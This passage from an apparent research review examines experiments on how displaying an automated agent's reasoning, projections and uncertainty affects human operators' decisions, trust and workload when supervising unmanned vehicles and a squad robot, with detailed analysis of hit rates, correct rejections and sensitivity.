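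|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection rate | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Decisions that were right | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Missions in which participants chose Plan A | 64% | 67% | 63% |

Bhaskara reports the first two rates for the fuller displays and the size of each increase. Subtracting the increases gives the rates for the plan-only display. The last two rows are calculated using the mix of five good and three bad recommendations in each block.

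When the agent showed only its plan, participants were right in 68% of missions, only slightly more often than if they had always agreed with the agent. Adding the agent's reasons raised the rate at which they accepted good plans (hits) by 11 percentage points and the rate at which they rejected bad ones (correct rejections) by 12.

Adding uncertainty raised the hit rate by only two more points, which was not statistically significant. Bhaskara concludes that reasoning alone was enough to improve the acceptance of good advice. But adding uncertainty also raised the correct rejection rate by a statistically significant 14 points, more than adding reasons had. The benefit of the third display was therefore almost entirely in correct rejections. The hit rate also had less room to improve, since participants with the second display already accepted more than four of the five good plans in a block.

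The agent's expressions of doubt probably did more than make people more suspicious of it. If participants had rejected more plans without getting better at judging them, a correct rejection rate of 81% would have come with a hit rate of about 75%, but the actual hit rate was 89%. Sensitivity (d′), estimated from the averages, rose from about 0.8 with the plan alone to 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty.

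A warning about uncertainty may help people identify which information matters to a plan. A participant who reads that the effect of fog on speed is uncertain has a reason to recall whether a patrol report mentioned fog. Without the warning, the participant would have to work out which of the four messages were relevant. This would explain how participants caught more bad plans without rejecting more good ones, but the researchers did not test it.

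### Was trust best calibrated with the fullest display?

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* makes a stronger claim about the third display, that trust was best calibrated with it, meaning that participants followed the agent when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. The claim holds in that sense, although almost all of the third display's advantage over the second came from correct rejections.

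Calibration can also mean that a person relies on an agent about as often as the agent is right. Participants were already close to this when they saw only the plan. They chose Plan A in 64% of missions, and it was right in 62.5%, but they agreed with the agent on the wrong occasions. The fuller displays barely changed how often they agreed, but helped them agree at the right times. Recording only how often people accepted the agent's advice would have missed this improvement.

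In the trust questionnaire, participants rated statements such as whether the system was deceptive, separately for different stages of its work. The researchers analysed the ratings for two stages, analysing information and selecting a decision. Ratings of the agent's analysis did not differ between displays. The researchers had expected this because the information supporting each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Ratings of the agent's decisions were higher with the third display than with the first, while the second did not differ significantly from either.

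The agent was wrong equally often with every display, so higher average trust in its decisions is not evidence of better calibration. Participants may have trusted the agent more because they could catch its errors, which would be sensible, or because the more detailed display made it seem more competent. The comparison also used only the ratings from each participant's first block of missions, so the ratings for the three displays came from different people.

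The result is also limited because the supporting information was always accurate, so participants never encountered an agent that gave a false reason for a bad plan. The experiment shows only that people can use truthful but incomplete explanations to find errors. An operator used to such explanations might be less prepared for a faulty one.

### The cost in time and effort

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload, on either the NASA-TLX or objective measures, or in the time participants took to choose a plan. They contrasted this with earlier research, in which transparency had improved performance but had drawbacks. Participants also rated both fuller displays as more usable than the plan alone.

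The extra information plausibly saved as much effort as it required. A participant who sees only a plan has to work out from the map and messages whether it makes sense, while one who also sees the agent's reasons can check them directly. Chen and colleagues expected something similar of Level 3 information when they proposed the model. But the lack of a significant difference does not establish that participants needed equal effort with and without the extra information, and the result for time was different in the second experiment.

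The second experiment had 53 student participants, who each used all three displays. Accounts of the sparsest display differ. According to the summary of the 2020 paper by Stowers and colleagues, it gave only basic information, without explanation. Barnes and colleagues describe it as 1+2, which already included the agent's reasons, and the other two as 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U. Bhaskara's examples of the messages and the team's own 2018 review match the description by Barnes and colleagues. On that description, the experiment tested what projected outcomes and uncertainty add for people who already have the agent's reasons, not whether the reasons themselves help.

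The display clearly affected the number of correct responses, F(2,104) = 10.31. An F value this large would occur in fewer than one experiment in a thousand if the displays made no difference. The partial eta squared was 0.17, meaning that the display accounted for 17% of the variation in scores, excluding variation due to participants' general ability. These statistics do not identify which display was better or which kind of decision improved.

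Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was most evident in correct rejections, and that the hit rate followed the same trend. Both rates were significantly higher with the fullest display than with the sparsest. The fullest display added both projected outcomes and uncertainty information, so this comparison does not establish Barnes and colleagues' claim that uncertainty information improved performance. Establishing that would require a reliable difference between the 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U displays, which differed only in uncertainty information.

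As in the first experiment, workload did not increase significantly. But participants took significantly longer to decide with the fullest display than with the sparsest. Stowers and colleagues describe the delay as small and attribute it to the time needed to process more information. The redesigned screen may also have contributed, because participants had to look away from the map to read about the plans. The screen and the set of displays both changed between experiments, so the difference in their response-time results does not show which change slowed people down.

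The delay matters more when an operator has little time. Taking a few more seconds to avoid a bad plan is worthwhile during an hour-long search, but not when a vehicle is about to enter a dangerous area. Bhaskara recommends testing whether time pressure or additional tasks would weaken the benefits of transparency. An operator in a hurry might skip the uncertainty statements, and the fullest display would then take up more of the screen than a shorter one without helping more.

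### Better decisions with a less popular display

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) evaluated the redesigned interface with a focus group, brief usability tests and an experiment. Performance improved when the interface showed uncertainty, and participants relied more on key parts of the interface, but they appeared to find it less usable. Usability ratings in the experiment were highest for the display with projected outcomes and lowest for the one that added uncertainty. Bhaskara notes that the paper did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

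In the first experiment, by contrast, participants had rated the display with uncertainty as highly as the one with reasons alone. The format may explain the difference. The earlier screen showed some of the uncertainty by making wedges and icons transparent, whereas the later one showed each uncertainty in words together with an assumption, which takes longer to read. Both experiments combined text with graphics, and neither measured their effects separately.

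The trust ratings in the second experiment also depended on the question. Participants trusted the agent's ability to analyse information most when it disclosed its uncertainty, but they trusted its suggestions most when it gave projected outcomes without uncertainty. This is reasonable for an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight, because admitting uncertainty can earn respect for its analysis and also make people more cautious about its advice. A designer who chose between these displays by asking people which one they liked, or which one made them trust the agent's suggestions, would have picked the display that led to fewer correct decisions.

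### Critical and complimentary agents

A follow-up experiment in the IMPACT programme varied the agent's transparency and whether its messages were critical or complimentary. The researchers analysed data from 26 participants. With higher transparency, participants reported relying on the agent more and finding it more useful. Their performance on the task did not improve, and they agreed with the critical agent less often.

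The result is a reason not to measure reliance with a questionnaire. People who read an agent's explanations and found them helpful may say that they relied on the agent, even if they would have made the same choices without the explanations. The earlier experiments avoided this problem by counting the choices.

The lower agreement with the critical agent is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations people rejected. Transparency may have made them better at rejecting bad advice, or it may have encouraged disuse, with people rejecting good advice because the additional text exposed them to more of a tone they disliked. The unchanged performance is compatible with a mixture of the two.

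The follow-up experiment may also have been too small to detect a real improvement. Even if all 26 people had used both levels of transparency, the more sensitive design, the experiment would have missed an improvement of half a standard deviation about three times in ten. The follow-up therefore does not overturn the earlier finding that fuller displays improve decisions, but it suggests that the benefit is not automatic and that the wording of an explanation can affect how people respond to it.

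### Short blocks and an agent that is often wrong

The group averages in these experiments are a poor guide to any one operator's performance. In the first experiment, each participant saw only three bad plans with each display, so an individual's correct rejection rate could be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. One different decision would change that rate by about 33 points, more than the 26-point improvement between the sparsest and fullest displays. The averages can show that a display helped participants overall, but not whether it helped the careless ones, the careful ones or both.

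Eight missions are also too few for complacency to develop, especially when participants saw a bad plan every two or three missions on average. Participants used all three displays, so those who began with the fullest may have learned what to look for in a plan and applied this later with the sparsest. The experiment would then underestimate the difference between the two displays.

The agent's frequent errors matter even more when applying the results to a more accurate agent. At the rates in the first experiment, a person with the fullest display was right in 86% of missions, far more than the 62.5% they would have got right by accepting every plan. If the same person kept accepting 89% of good plans and rejecting 81% of bad ones from an agent that was right 95% of the time, about 89% of their decisions would be right. They would do better by accepting every plan, unless accepting a bad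 plan did much more harm than rejecting a good one. The two strategies are equally accurate when the agent is right about 88% of the time.

Real operators would probably accept more advice from a more reliable agent, but they might also stop reading the explanations that had helped them catch errors. In a later, similar task, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023) found that more transparency did not reduce misuse of an agent that was right 90% of the time. An improvement measured with an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight may not hold for the more reliable agents that armed forces would want to use.

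Using students could bias the results in either direction. Students know little about unmanned vehicles, so they may need explanations that an experienced operator would find obvious. But experienced operators could notice that an agent has overlooked something that no message mentioned, and the agent's reasons might help them more than they helped the students. The students also had all the information they needed to identify the right plan, which operators in the field often lack.

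Barnes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the experiments verified the main tenets of the SAT model, because the insights from transparency helped operators adjust the agent's plans to changing conditions. The IMPACT experiments provide good evidence that participants made better choices, but they did not measure situation awareness, as Bhaskara points out, so they cannot show that participants chose better because they understood the agent better. Some may have just matched a word in the agent's reasons, such as "fog", to a word in a recent message. Participants also could not adjust the plans, as operators of the full IMPACT system can, but only choose between Plan A and Plan B.

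## Experiments on monitoring a robot teammate

The IMPACT experiments recorded whether people chose the right plan but did not measure their situation awareness. In another US military project, the Autonomous Squad Member, participants instead watched a simulated robot and answered questions about it, with no recommendation to accept or reject. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), classes this as a monitoring-only task because participants never had to intervene.

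### The robot and its icons

The Autonomous Squad Member is a "robotic mule", a small ground vehicle that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and drives itself to a meeting point. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the robot considers its surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and what its human teammates seem to be doing. It uses this information to decide which of its competing motivators should come first, such as completing the mission or saving resources for later. It then chooses an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or taking cover, and predicts how the action will affect its resources.

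The later versions of the display put this information in an "at a glance" panel in a corner of the screen, with separate icons for the robot's current action, main motivator and predicted resource use. If the robot leaves the road, for example, the panel might show that it is going round an obstacle, that its main motivator is saving time, and that its predicted resource use is moderate.

According to Bhaskara, the icons show one red block for a low cost, two for a moderate cost and three for a severe one. A solid block next to a half-transparent one means that the robot rates a low cost as certain and a moderate one as possible. On the map, a halo marks hazards whose locations are uncertain.

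### Three groups of students

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested an earlier display on 45 college students. They assigned 15 students to each of three groups, and each group used a different version:

- The *status* group saw icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned from green to yellow or red as these got worse.
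- The *reasoning* group also saw coloured regions on the map. Red regions were hazards, such as enemy shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green ones were helpful, such as areas with supporting fire.
- The *projection* group saw all of this, as well as which regions were uncertain and what state the robot's resources should be in at the end of the route.

After about 45 minutes of training, the students watched the robot travel through six scenarios. They answered each of eight questions about it 18 times over the session.

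| Average score | Status | Reasoning | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, on four questions | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before the task | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

Awareness was practically the same in all three groups. The groups differed on a combined test of the four questions (p = 0.014), but not reliably on any single question. Boyce and colleagues excluded the questions about hazards from this comparison because the status group could not see the hazards, so its correct answer would have been "I don't know". The remaining four questions were about the robot's resources, such as which were currently green. Every group had icons for these, so a difference was unlikely. The comparison therefore mainly tested whether the extra information distracted people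 from the status icons. The extra information did not noticeably distract them.

Trust rose only in the reasoning group, and the difference between the groups in how trust changed was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence that giving reasons raises trust. No two groups differed significantly, and a second questionnaire, on trust in robots, showed no such pattern (p = 0.68). The projection group also started with the highest trust, before its members had watched the robot at work, and ended with almost the same trust as the reasoning group.

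Most of the projection group may have ignored the information that only they received. When Boyce and colleagues asked the students which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 in this group named the current status icons. None named the predicted status icons or the uncertain regions. In the reasoning group, 11 named the coloured regions. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the predicted status look less like the current status, since the display used similar icons for both.

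They also say the experiment is better suited as a pilot study because the groups were so small. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment misses a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

### Four displays of the same robot

The next experiment used the "at a glance" panel and had each participant use every display, to reduce the effect of individual differences. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) and *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) report very similar designs and results. The Army later counted only three studies in the project, so the two papers may describe the same experiment, in which case their agreement is not a replication.

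In the 2017 paper, 60 participants monitored the robot while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. When the robot met an obstacle and reacted, the experimenters asked SAGAT-style questions about it. The four displays followed the cumulative sequence:

| Display | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's location, goal and resources, its view of the surroundings and the squad, and the strongest current influence on its reasoning |
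| 1+2 | The main motivator behind its actions and plans |
| 1+2+3 | The predicted cost of the action and the time needed to reach the destination |
| 1+2+3+U | The robot's uncertainty about what it was showing |

Participants understood the robot's reasons better with 1+2+3 than with 1+2, and predicted its future state better with 1+2+3 than with 1 or 1+2. Their perception of its current state did not differ between displays. Trust was highest with 1+2+3, and significantly higher than with 1 or 1+2. The effects were modest. The display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and 10% of the variation in trust.

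These results only partly fit the SAT model, under which the motivator icon should have improved comprehension and the predictions should have improved projection. Instead, comprehension improved when the display added predictions. People may have inferred the reason for an action from its predicted losses. For example, someone who saw a prediction that taking cover would lose time could infer that the robot was prioritizing something else. The motivator icon may also have added little because the sparsest display already showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning.

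The two squad robot experiments also differed in what they counted as "reasoning" information. Boyce and colleagues added hazards to the map at Level 2, while the later experiment already included the robot's view of its surroundings at Level 1. A student in the earlier experiment's status group could not have known that the robot had crossed a hazard, but a participant with the later Level 1 display could. Level 2 therefore added much more information to Level 1 in the earlier experiment.

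The improvement in projection may simply reflect recall. If the questions were about the robot's future resources or arrival time, participants with the 1+2+3 display could have remembered the answers from the screen, while the others had to work them out. Having those answers on screen helps an operator, but it does not show that the display made people better at anticipating events the robot had not forecast.

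Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness or trust, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, summarize two studies with the same limit, where trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the interface added uncertainty information. But in Mercado and colleagues' plan-choice experiment, this information helped people reject bad plans. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Someone deciding whether to send a boat can use a warning that fog may slow it, but a participant who only watches the robot has no decision to change. The awareness questions also may not have depended on what the robot was unsure of.

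### Longer looks but no higher ratings

Participants did not rate their workload higher with the fuller displays, but their eye movements differed. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that in a squad robot experiment, *fixations* (pauses when the eye rests on one spot) grew longer as the display added motivators, predictions and uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found more "cognitive processing" with the fuller displays, which appears to be the same result.

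The two measures can disagree because a longer fixation suggests that a person is taking in more from one place, while the NASA-TLX measures how demanding the task felt. People can take in more without feeling pressed if they have attention to spare, as they probably do when watching a robot that never needs help. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly interpret the longer fixations as more information processing, and conclude that transparency did not generally overload participants in the experiments they reviewed.

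The measures also cover different stretches of time. An eye tracker records each look at the robot's panel, whereas a rating at the end sums up the whole task, including the search for threats. If a participant spends five minutes of a 20-minute mission looking at the panel, and each look becomes 10% longer, the total increases by 30 seconds. The eye tracker could detect this easily, but the participant might not notice it.

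Ratings vary so much between people that an experiment can miss moderate effects. In the three-group experiment, the projection group rated its workload about four points higher than the reasoning group did, but individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 17. With groups of 15, an experiment would miss a true four-point difference about nine times in ten. The later experiment's finding of no difference is more informative because the same 60 people rated every display.

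Participants answered better with the 1+2+3 display, which suggests that at least some of their longer fixations were worthwhile. The case for the uncertainty icons is weaker, because any extra attention people gave them did not improve their answers.

Giving people a competing task, such as watching for threats, is a more practical way to test whether a display demands too much attention. If the robot's panel distracts them from that task, they should miss more threats. In one squad robot experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency made little difference to how accurately people detected targets. This is reassuring for a quiet simulation, but it may not hold in combat, where soldiers have much less attention to spare.

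Mercado and colleagues found no such increase in eye-tracking measures when people chose between plans, perhaps because the fuller displays saved participants some searching. People who only monitor a robot may just have more to look at when the display has more icons.

### When the robot makes mistakes

The last experiment in the project tested whether a deeper explanation helps when the robot is sometimes wrong. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) combined two depths of explanation with two levels of reliability, and each participant experienced all four combinations. Participants looked for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course.

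According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the robot always displayed its action, the reason for it and the expected outcome. In some trials it also displayed the underlying logic of its decision. Even the simpler display therefore covered all three levels of the SAT model, so the experiment tested the effect of adding detail to Level 2, not of adding a level.

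The deeper explanation did not improve awareness or target detection, or change workload. The robot's reliability did not affect these either, but it strongly affected participants' opinions of the robot. After seeing an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable, even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in their own assessments for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the robot less, and considered an unreliable robot less intelligent, likeable and safe.

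Lower trust after an error is reasonable, because a robot that has made one mistake may make another, and a few good actions later are limited evidence that it will not. Trust would be badly calibrated only if it stayed lower than the robot's overall record justified, which could lead to disuse.

Participants may also have needed little explanation to notice the robot's errors. The human soldiers always responded correctly to events, so participants could see that something was wrong when the robot behaved differently, even if they didn't know the logic behind its mistake. In the IMPACT task, by contrast, a bad plan could look sensible until participants compared the agent's reasons with a recent message.

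The deeper explanation raised trust only in the robot's ability to collect and filter information. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory suggests that detailed explanations may offset some effects of unreliability in particular tasks. But greater trust in how a robot collects information might be misplaced if the robot misreads its surroundings. The result would be encouraging only if the robot's information was sound and its mistakes arose later, when it decided how to act.

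### A robot that sends text messages

In a 2020 experiment by Guznov, Joseph Lyons and colleagues, a person supervised a ground robot that sent text messages about what it was doing. The researchers varied how much information the messages contained and whether the robot used "we" statements to present itself as part of a team. Lyons had proposed the broader transparency scheme in 2013.

As well as monitoring the robot, participants in this task had to put it back on its track whenever it left. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, a simpler message gave only the obstacle the robot had detected and its turn, while a fuller one might add that it was turning to avoid a collision. Awareness did not differ between these messages, which is not surprising. Most people can guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle, so the comparison was a weak test of Level 3 information.

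Transparency increased rated workload, unlike in the squad robot experiments. The increase came mainly from the NASA-TLX question about physical demand, which is odd for a change in message content. Guznov and colleagues concluded that the longer messages gave participants more to read, which they may have reported as physical demand.

This explanation is plausible because people have to read a message word by word, and may have to look away from the robot to do so, but can take in an icon at a glance. However, the experiment could not separate the effect of more text from the effect of more information, because the two increased together. Giving the same information in icons, or adding irrelevant text to the simpler messages, would test the explanation directly. The result is also weaker evidence of mental effort than a rise in the mental-demand rating would have been. Physical demand is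 one of six ratings, and testing six unrelated ratings separately at the usual 5% threshold gives about a one-in-four chance that at least one will differ by luck.

Guznov and colleagues found that increased transparency had both benefits and limitations. The "we" statements were ineffective and possibly harmful. Making a robot sound more like a teammate therefore does not replace giving people useful information, and it may give them more to read.

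### From watching to relying

The squad robot experiments cannot show whether transparency improves reliance, because participants could not accept or reject the robot's actions, whether or not they trusted it. Without those decisions, the experimenters could not calculate a hit rate, a correct rejection rate or d′.

Knowing a robot's reasons is also different from judging whether they are good. Suppose the robot takes cover because it has detected shelling ahead. A participant who reports this reason has answered the awareness question correctly, but to decide whether to overrule the robot, they would also need to know whether the shelling had stopped. Better awareness can help people make a good decision, but they may fail to check the robot's reasons, lack the information to check them, or be too busy with another task to intervene.

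Higher trust is even less conclusive, because people may trust every robot more, whether or not the robot deserves it. If transparency improved calibration, it would widen the gap between trust in a reliable robot and trust in an unreliable one. The 2020 experiment had the conditions needed to test this. Reliability determined trust regardless of how much the robot explained, which suggests that the deeper explanation did not make people's trust more selective.

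Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, nevertheless summarise the earlier studies of one-way communication as evidence that people trust a more transparent agent more and consider it more intelligent. The squad robot experiments support this more clearly when a display adds predictions than when it gives a more detailed explanation. Seeing the robot as intelligent may also be a risk if it leads people to check the robot less.

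In a later experiment, reported in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) had people identify targets while working with a simulated robot. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked the participant for it. Participants found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. Replying to the robot may have taken attention away from the targets.

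Adding a stop button to the squad robot task would let experimenters test reliance. They could count how often participants stopped mistaken actions and how often they interrupted sound ones, and compare both rates across the displays. The mistakes would have to be hard to spot without the robot's explanation. Participants could intervene in Guznov and colleagues' task, but they could easily see when the robot had left its track, so deciding to correct it required little judgement about its reasoning.

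## Repeated-trial experiments on accuracy and bias towards agreement

Participants in the squad robot experiments did not have to decide whether to rely on the robot, and the first IMPACT experiment tested each display on only three bad plans per person. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run experiments in which each person makes a hundred or more decisions about an agent's advice, enough to calculate each person's sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c).

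### The Recommender task

Monica Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft used a typical version of the task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In a two-hour session, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions for course credit and a performance-based bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. In each mission, a map showed a search area and two unmanned vehicles, and the participant had up to 25 seconds to choose the better vehicle. An agent called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. After the choice, the screen showed whether the agent and the participant had been right.

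The better vehicle depended on three numbers: its travel time, how easily others could discover it, and its fuel use. Each mission weighted these numbers differently. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, participants could look at one number and ignore the rest, but with 45%, 45% and 10% they had to combine at least two. Rain and other conditions on a vehicle's route also changed its numbers, and symbols on the map showed by how much. Both displays showed all of this information, so participants could always work out the answer without the agent.

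The agent was right in 75% of missions. Each participant used one display for 100 missions and the other for the next 100, with the order varied between participants. They therefore saw 25 bad recommendations with each display, and a different decision on one of these changed a participant's correct rejection rate for that display by only 4 percentage points.

### How the display reveals a mistake

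The low-transparency display showed only how much weight the agent gave to each of the three numbers, using taller table rows for heavier weights. This is roughly Level 1 of the SAT model. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the agent rated better on each number, and three bar charts of its calculations. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the agent had taken into account, along with the amount it had added or subtracted for each. The researchers class this display as Levels 1+2+3 because it includes the projected effects of the conditions, but much of it shows how the agent reached its answer, which is closer to Level 2.

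The agent erred by either missing a condition completely or miscalculating its effect. Suppose arrival time has a weight of 80%, and a ground vehicle would normally take 20 minutes and a drone 24. Fog on the ground vehicle's route adds 10 minutes, so the drone is the right choice. The fuller display would show the following for the ground vehicle.

| Agent's calculation | Symbol above the bar | Time in the bar | Plan A |
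|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fog, +10 | 30 minutes | Drone |
| Misses the fog | None | 20 minutes | Ground vehicle |
| Miscalculates the fog | Fog, +2 | 22 minutes | Ground vehicle |

With the fuller display, a participant could catch either mistake by comparing the chart with the map, which still shows fog adding 10 minutes. With the sparse display, they would have to redo the whole comparison. But in both faulty cases, the fuller display labels the ground vehicle "better" on time and puts a green border around its bar, with nothing to mark the mistake. Here the explanation itself contains the error, whereas in Mercado and colleagues' IMPACT experiment the information supporting a bad plan was always accurate.

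In 10% of the missions where the agent recommended the right vehicle, it had made a mistake too small to affect the result. The researchers included these missions so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they noticed a mistake.

### More good advice accepted, but no less bad advice

The fuller display improved almost every measure except the correct rejection rate. The last column gives partial eta squared. Researchers commonly treat a value of 0.06 as a medium effect and 0.14 as a large one.

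| Average | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | No significant effect |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 0.09 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
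| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 0.05 |

(One table in the paper prints the two hit rates the wrong way round, but its statistical tests and its more detailed averages agree with the order given here.)

Over 100 missions, participants with the fuller display accepted about 68 of the 75 good recommendations, up from 64 or 65. They still accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%.

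Participants also completed 20 practice missions without the agent and chose the right vehicle in about 83% of them. When the agent later gave them bad advice, they chose the right vehicle only 72% or 73% of the time, although by then they had more experience. The comparison is rough because the missions with bad advice may have been harder, but it suggests that bad advice led some people to choose a vehicle they would have rejected on their own, and that seeing the agent's calculations did not prevent this.

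Participants varied much more in how they handled bad advice than good. Correct rejection rates averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with about 8 for hit rates. With 25 bad recommendations per display, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points in correct rejection rates, so some people were consistently much better than others at catching the agent's errors.

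About half of the participants also saw a label marking the agent as "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The labels did not improve accuracy, speed or workload overall. Participants agreed with the agent more often when it was highly confident, whether it was right or wrong, and their sensitivity stayed the same.

### What the stronger bias means

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* warns designers that more transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. The change in c is weaker evidence for this than it appears. When only the hit rate improves, c falls by half as much as d′ rises. Here d′ rose by 0.34 and c fell by 0.14, so most of the "stronger bias" reflects the higher hit rate. If participants had become more willing to agree without judging any better, a hit rate of 91% would have come with a correct rejection rate of about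 63%.

The fuller display therefore neither increased nor reduced misuse in this experiment. It would help an operator who wants to accept good plans quickly, but would barely help one whose main job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

### The same pattern in related experiments

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments with a similar task. These also included a condition where participants chose the display themselves. Gegoff and colleagues had earlier compared a medium-transparency display, which gave the agent's final scores, with a high-transparency one that also showed how the agent had calculated them.

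| Experiment | Participants | Agent reliability | Hit rate, sparser to fuller display | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 75% | 86% to 91% | No significant change |
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% to 94% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | 88% to 92% | No significant change |
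| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Significant increase | No significant change |

In the first of the two 2025 experiments, c fell from −0.30 to −0.48 but sensitivity did not improve, so participants did seem to become more willing to agree without judging better. Two differences from the other experiments may explain this result. Participants saw the weights and conditions for six seconds before the advice appeared, so they could begin working out the answer themselves. The two displays also alternated unpredictably from mission to mission, which may have kept participants from developing a routine for reading the fuller one.

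The second experiment removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. Participants who used the fuller display in their first block did no better than those who began with the sparse one. In the third and last block, those with the fuller display had a higher hit rate and greater sensitivity, and decided faster. People may need practice before they can use an agent's calculations efficiently, in which case short experiments would underestimate the benefit. The last-block comparisons used different people for each display, with only about 30 in each group, so they are less certain than the results for the whole sample.

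Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled their two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. On average, the fuller display increased the hit rate, sensitivity and bias towards agreement, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload. It did not improve the correct rejection rate. They conclude that judgement improved because participants accepted more good advice, not because they rejected more bad advice.

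### Two less favourable results

In Bhaskara and colleagues' (2021) experiment, reported in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*, more transparency lowered correct rejections and sensitivity and increased bias towards agreement, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Participants accepted more bad advice and became worse at telling it from good advice. The drop in sensitivity makes this much stronger evidence of harm than a change in c alone.

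Van de Merwe and colleagues, whose review came out before most of these experiments, report that transparency improved decision accuracy in a study with the Recommender. If this is the same experiment, both accounts could still be correct, because accuracy is calculated over all decisions. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, and a new display raises the hit rate from 86% to 95% but lowers the correct rejection rate from 72% to 48%. Accuracy would rise slightly, from 82.5% to about 83%, even though d′ would fall from 1.66 to 1.59 and the operator would accept almost twice as much bad advice.

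Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, gave separate groups a sparser or a fuller display and varied how much money a wrong decision cost. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty. The fuller display did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but it led people to use the calculator less. It also saved time on high-risk missions, which took longer than low-risk ones only with the sparser display.

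The pooled average probably leaves out both of these experiments. All four earlier experiments in it found greater sensitivity with more transparency, so Bhaskara and colleagues' experiment cannot be one of them, and Loft and colleagues' result does not fit either. The average fairly summarises the later displays, which the researchers refined over several years, but it is too favourable an estimate of what an explanation will do in a new system.

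### Agents that are right more or less often

Gegoff and colleagues assigned 193 participants to four groups of 48 or 49. Each group used either the medium or high display with an agent that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Each participant completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each. The researchers described the agent as either only reasonably reliable or highly reliable, without giving the exact figure.

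Participants also had to say whether the agent's information was accurate. A decision counted as a hit only if they chose Plan A when it was right and also judged the information correctly. Someone who accepted a good plan without noticing a harmless mistake in the calculations did not score a hit. This stricter definition makes it harder to score well by agreeing with everything, but it also means the hit rates can't be compared directly with those from the other experiments.

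With the medium display, participants' hit rates were about one standard deviation lower when the agent was less reliable. With the high display, the agent's reliability made no significant difference to hit rates. An operator who knows that an agent is often wrong may reject good advice as well as bad, and seeing the agent's calculations seems to prevent much of this disuse. The high display also reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and workload from 57.6 to 53.0 on the 100-point NASA-TLX.

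Showing the calculations in the high display did not prevent misuse of the more reliable agent or help participants catch its rarer mistakes. With the high display, participants rejected 76% of the bad plans from the 65% reliable agent but only 65% of those from the 90% reliable agent. With the medium display, they rejected 67% of the bad plans from the 90% reliable agent.

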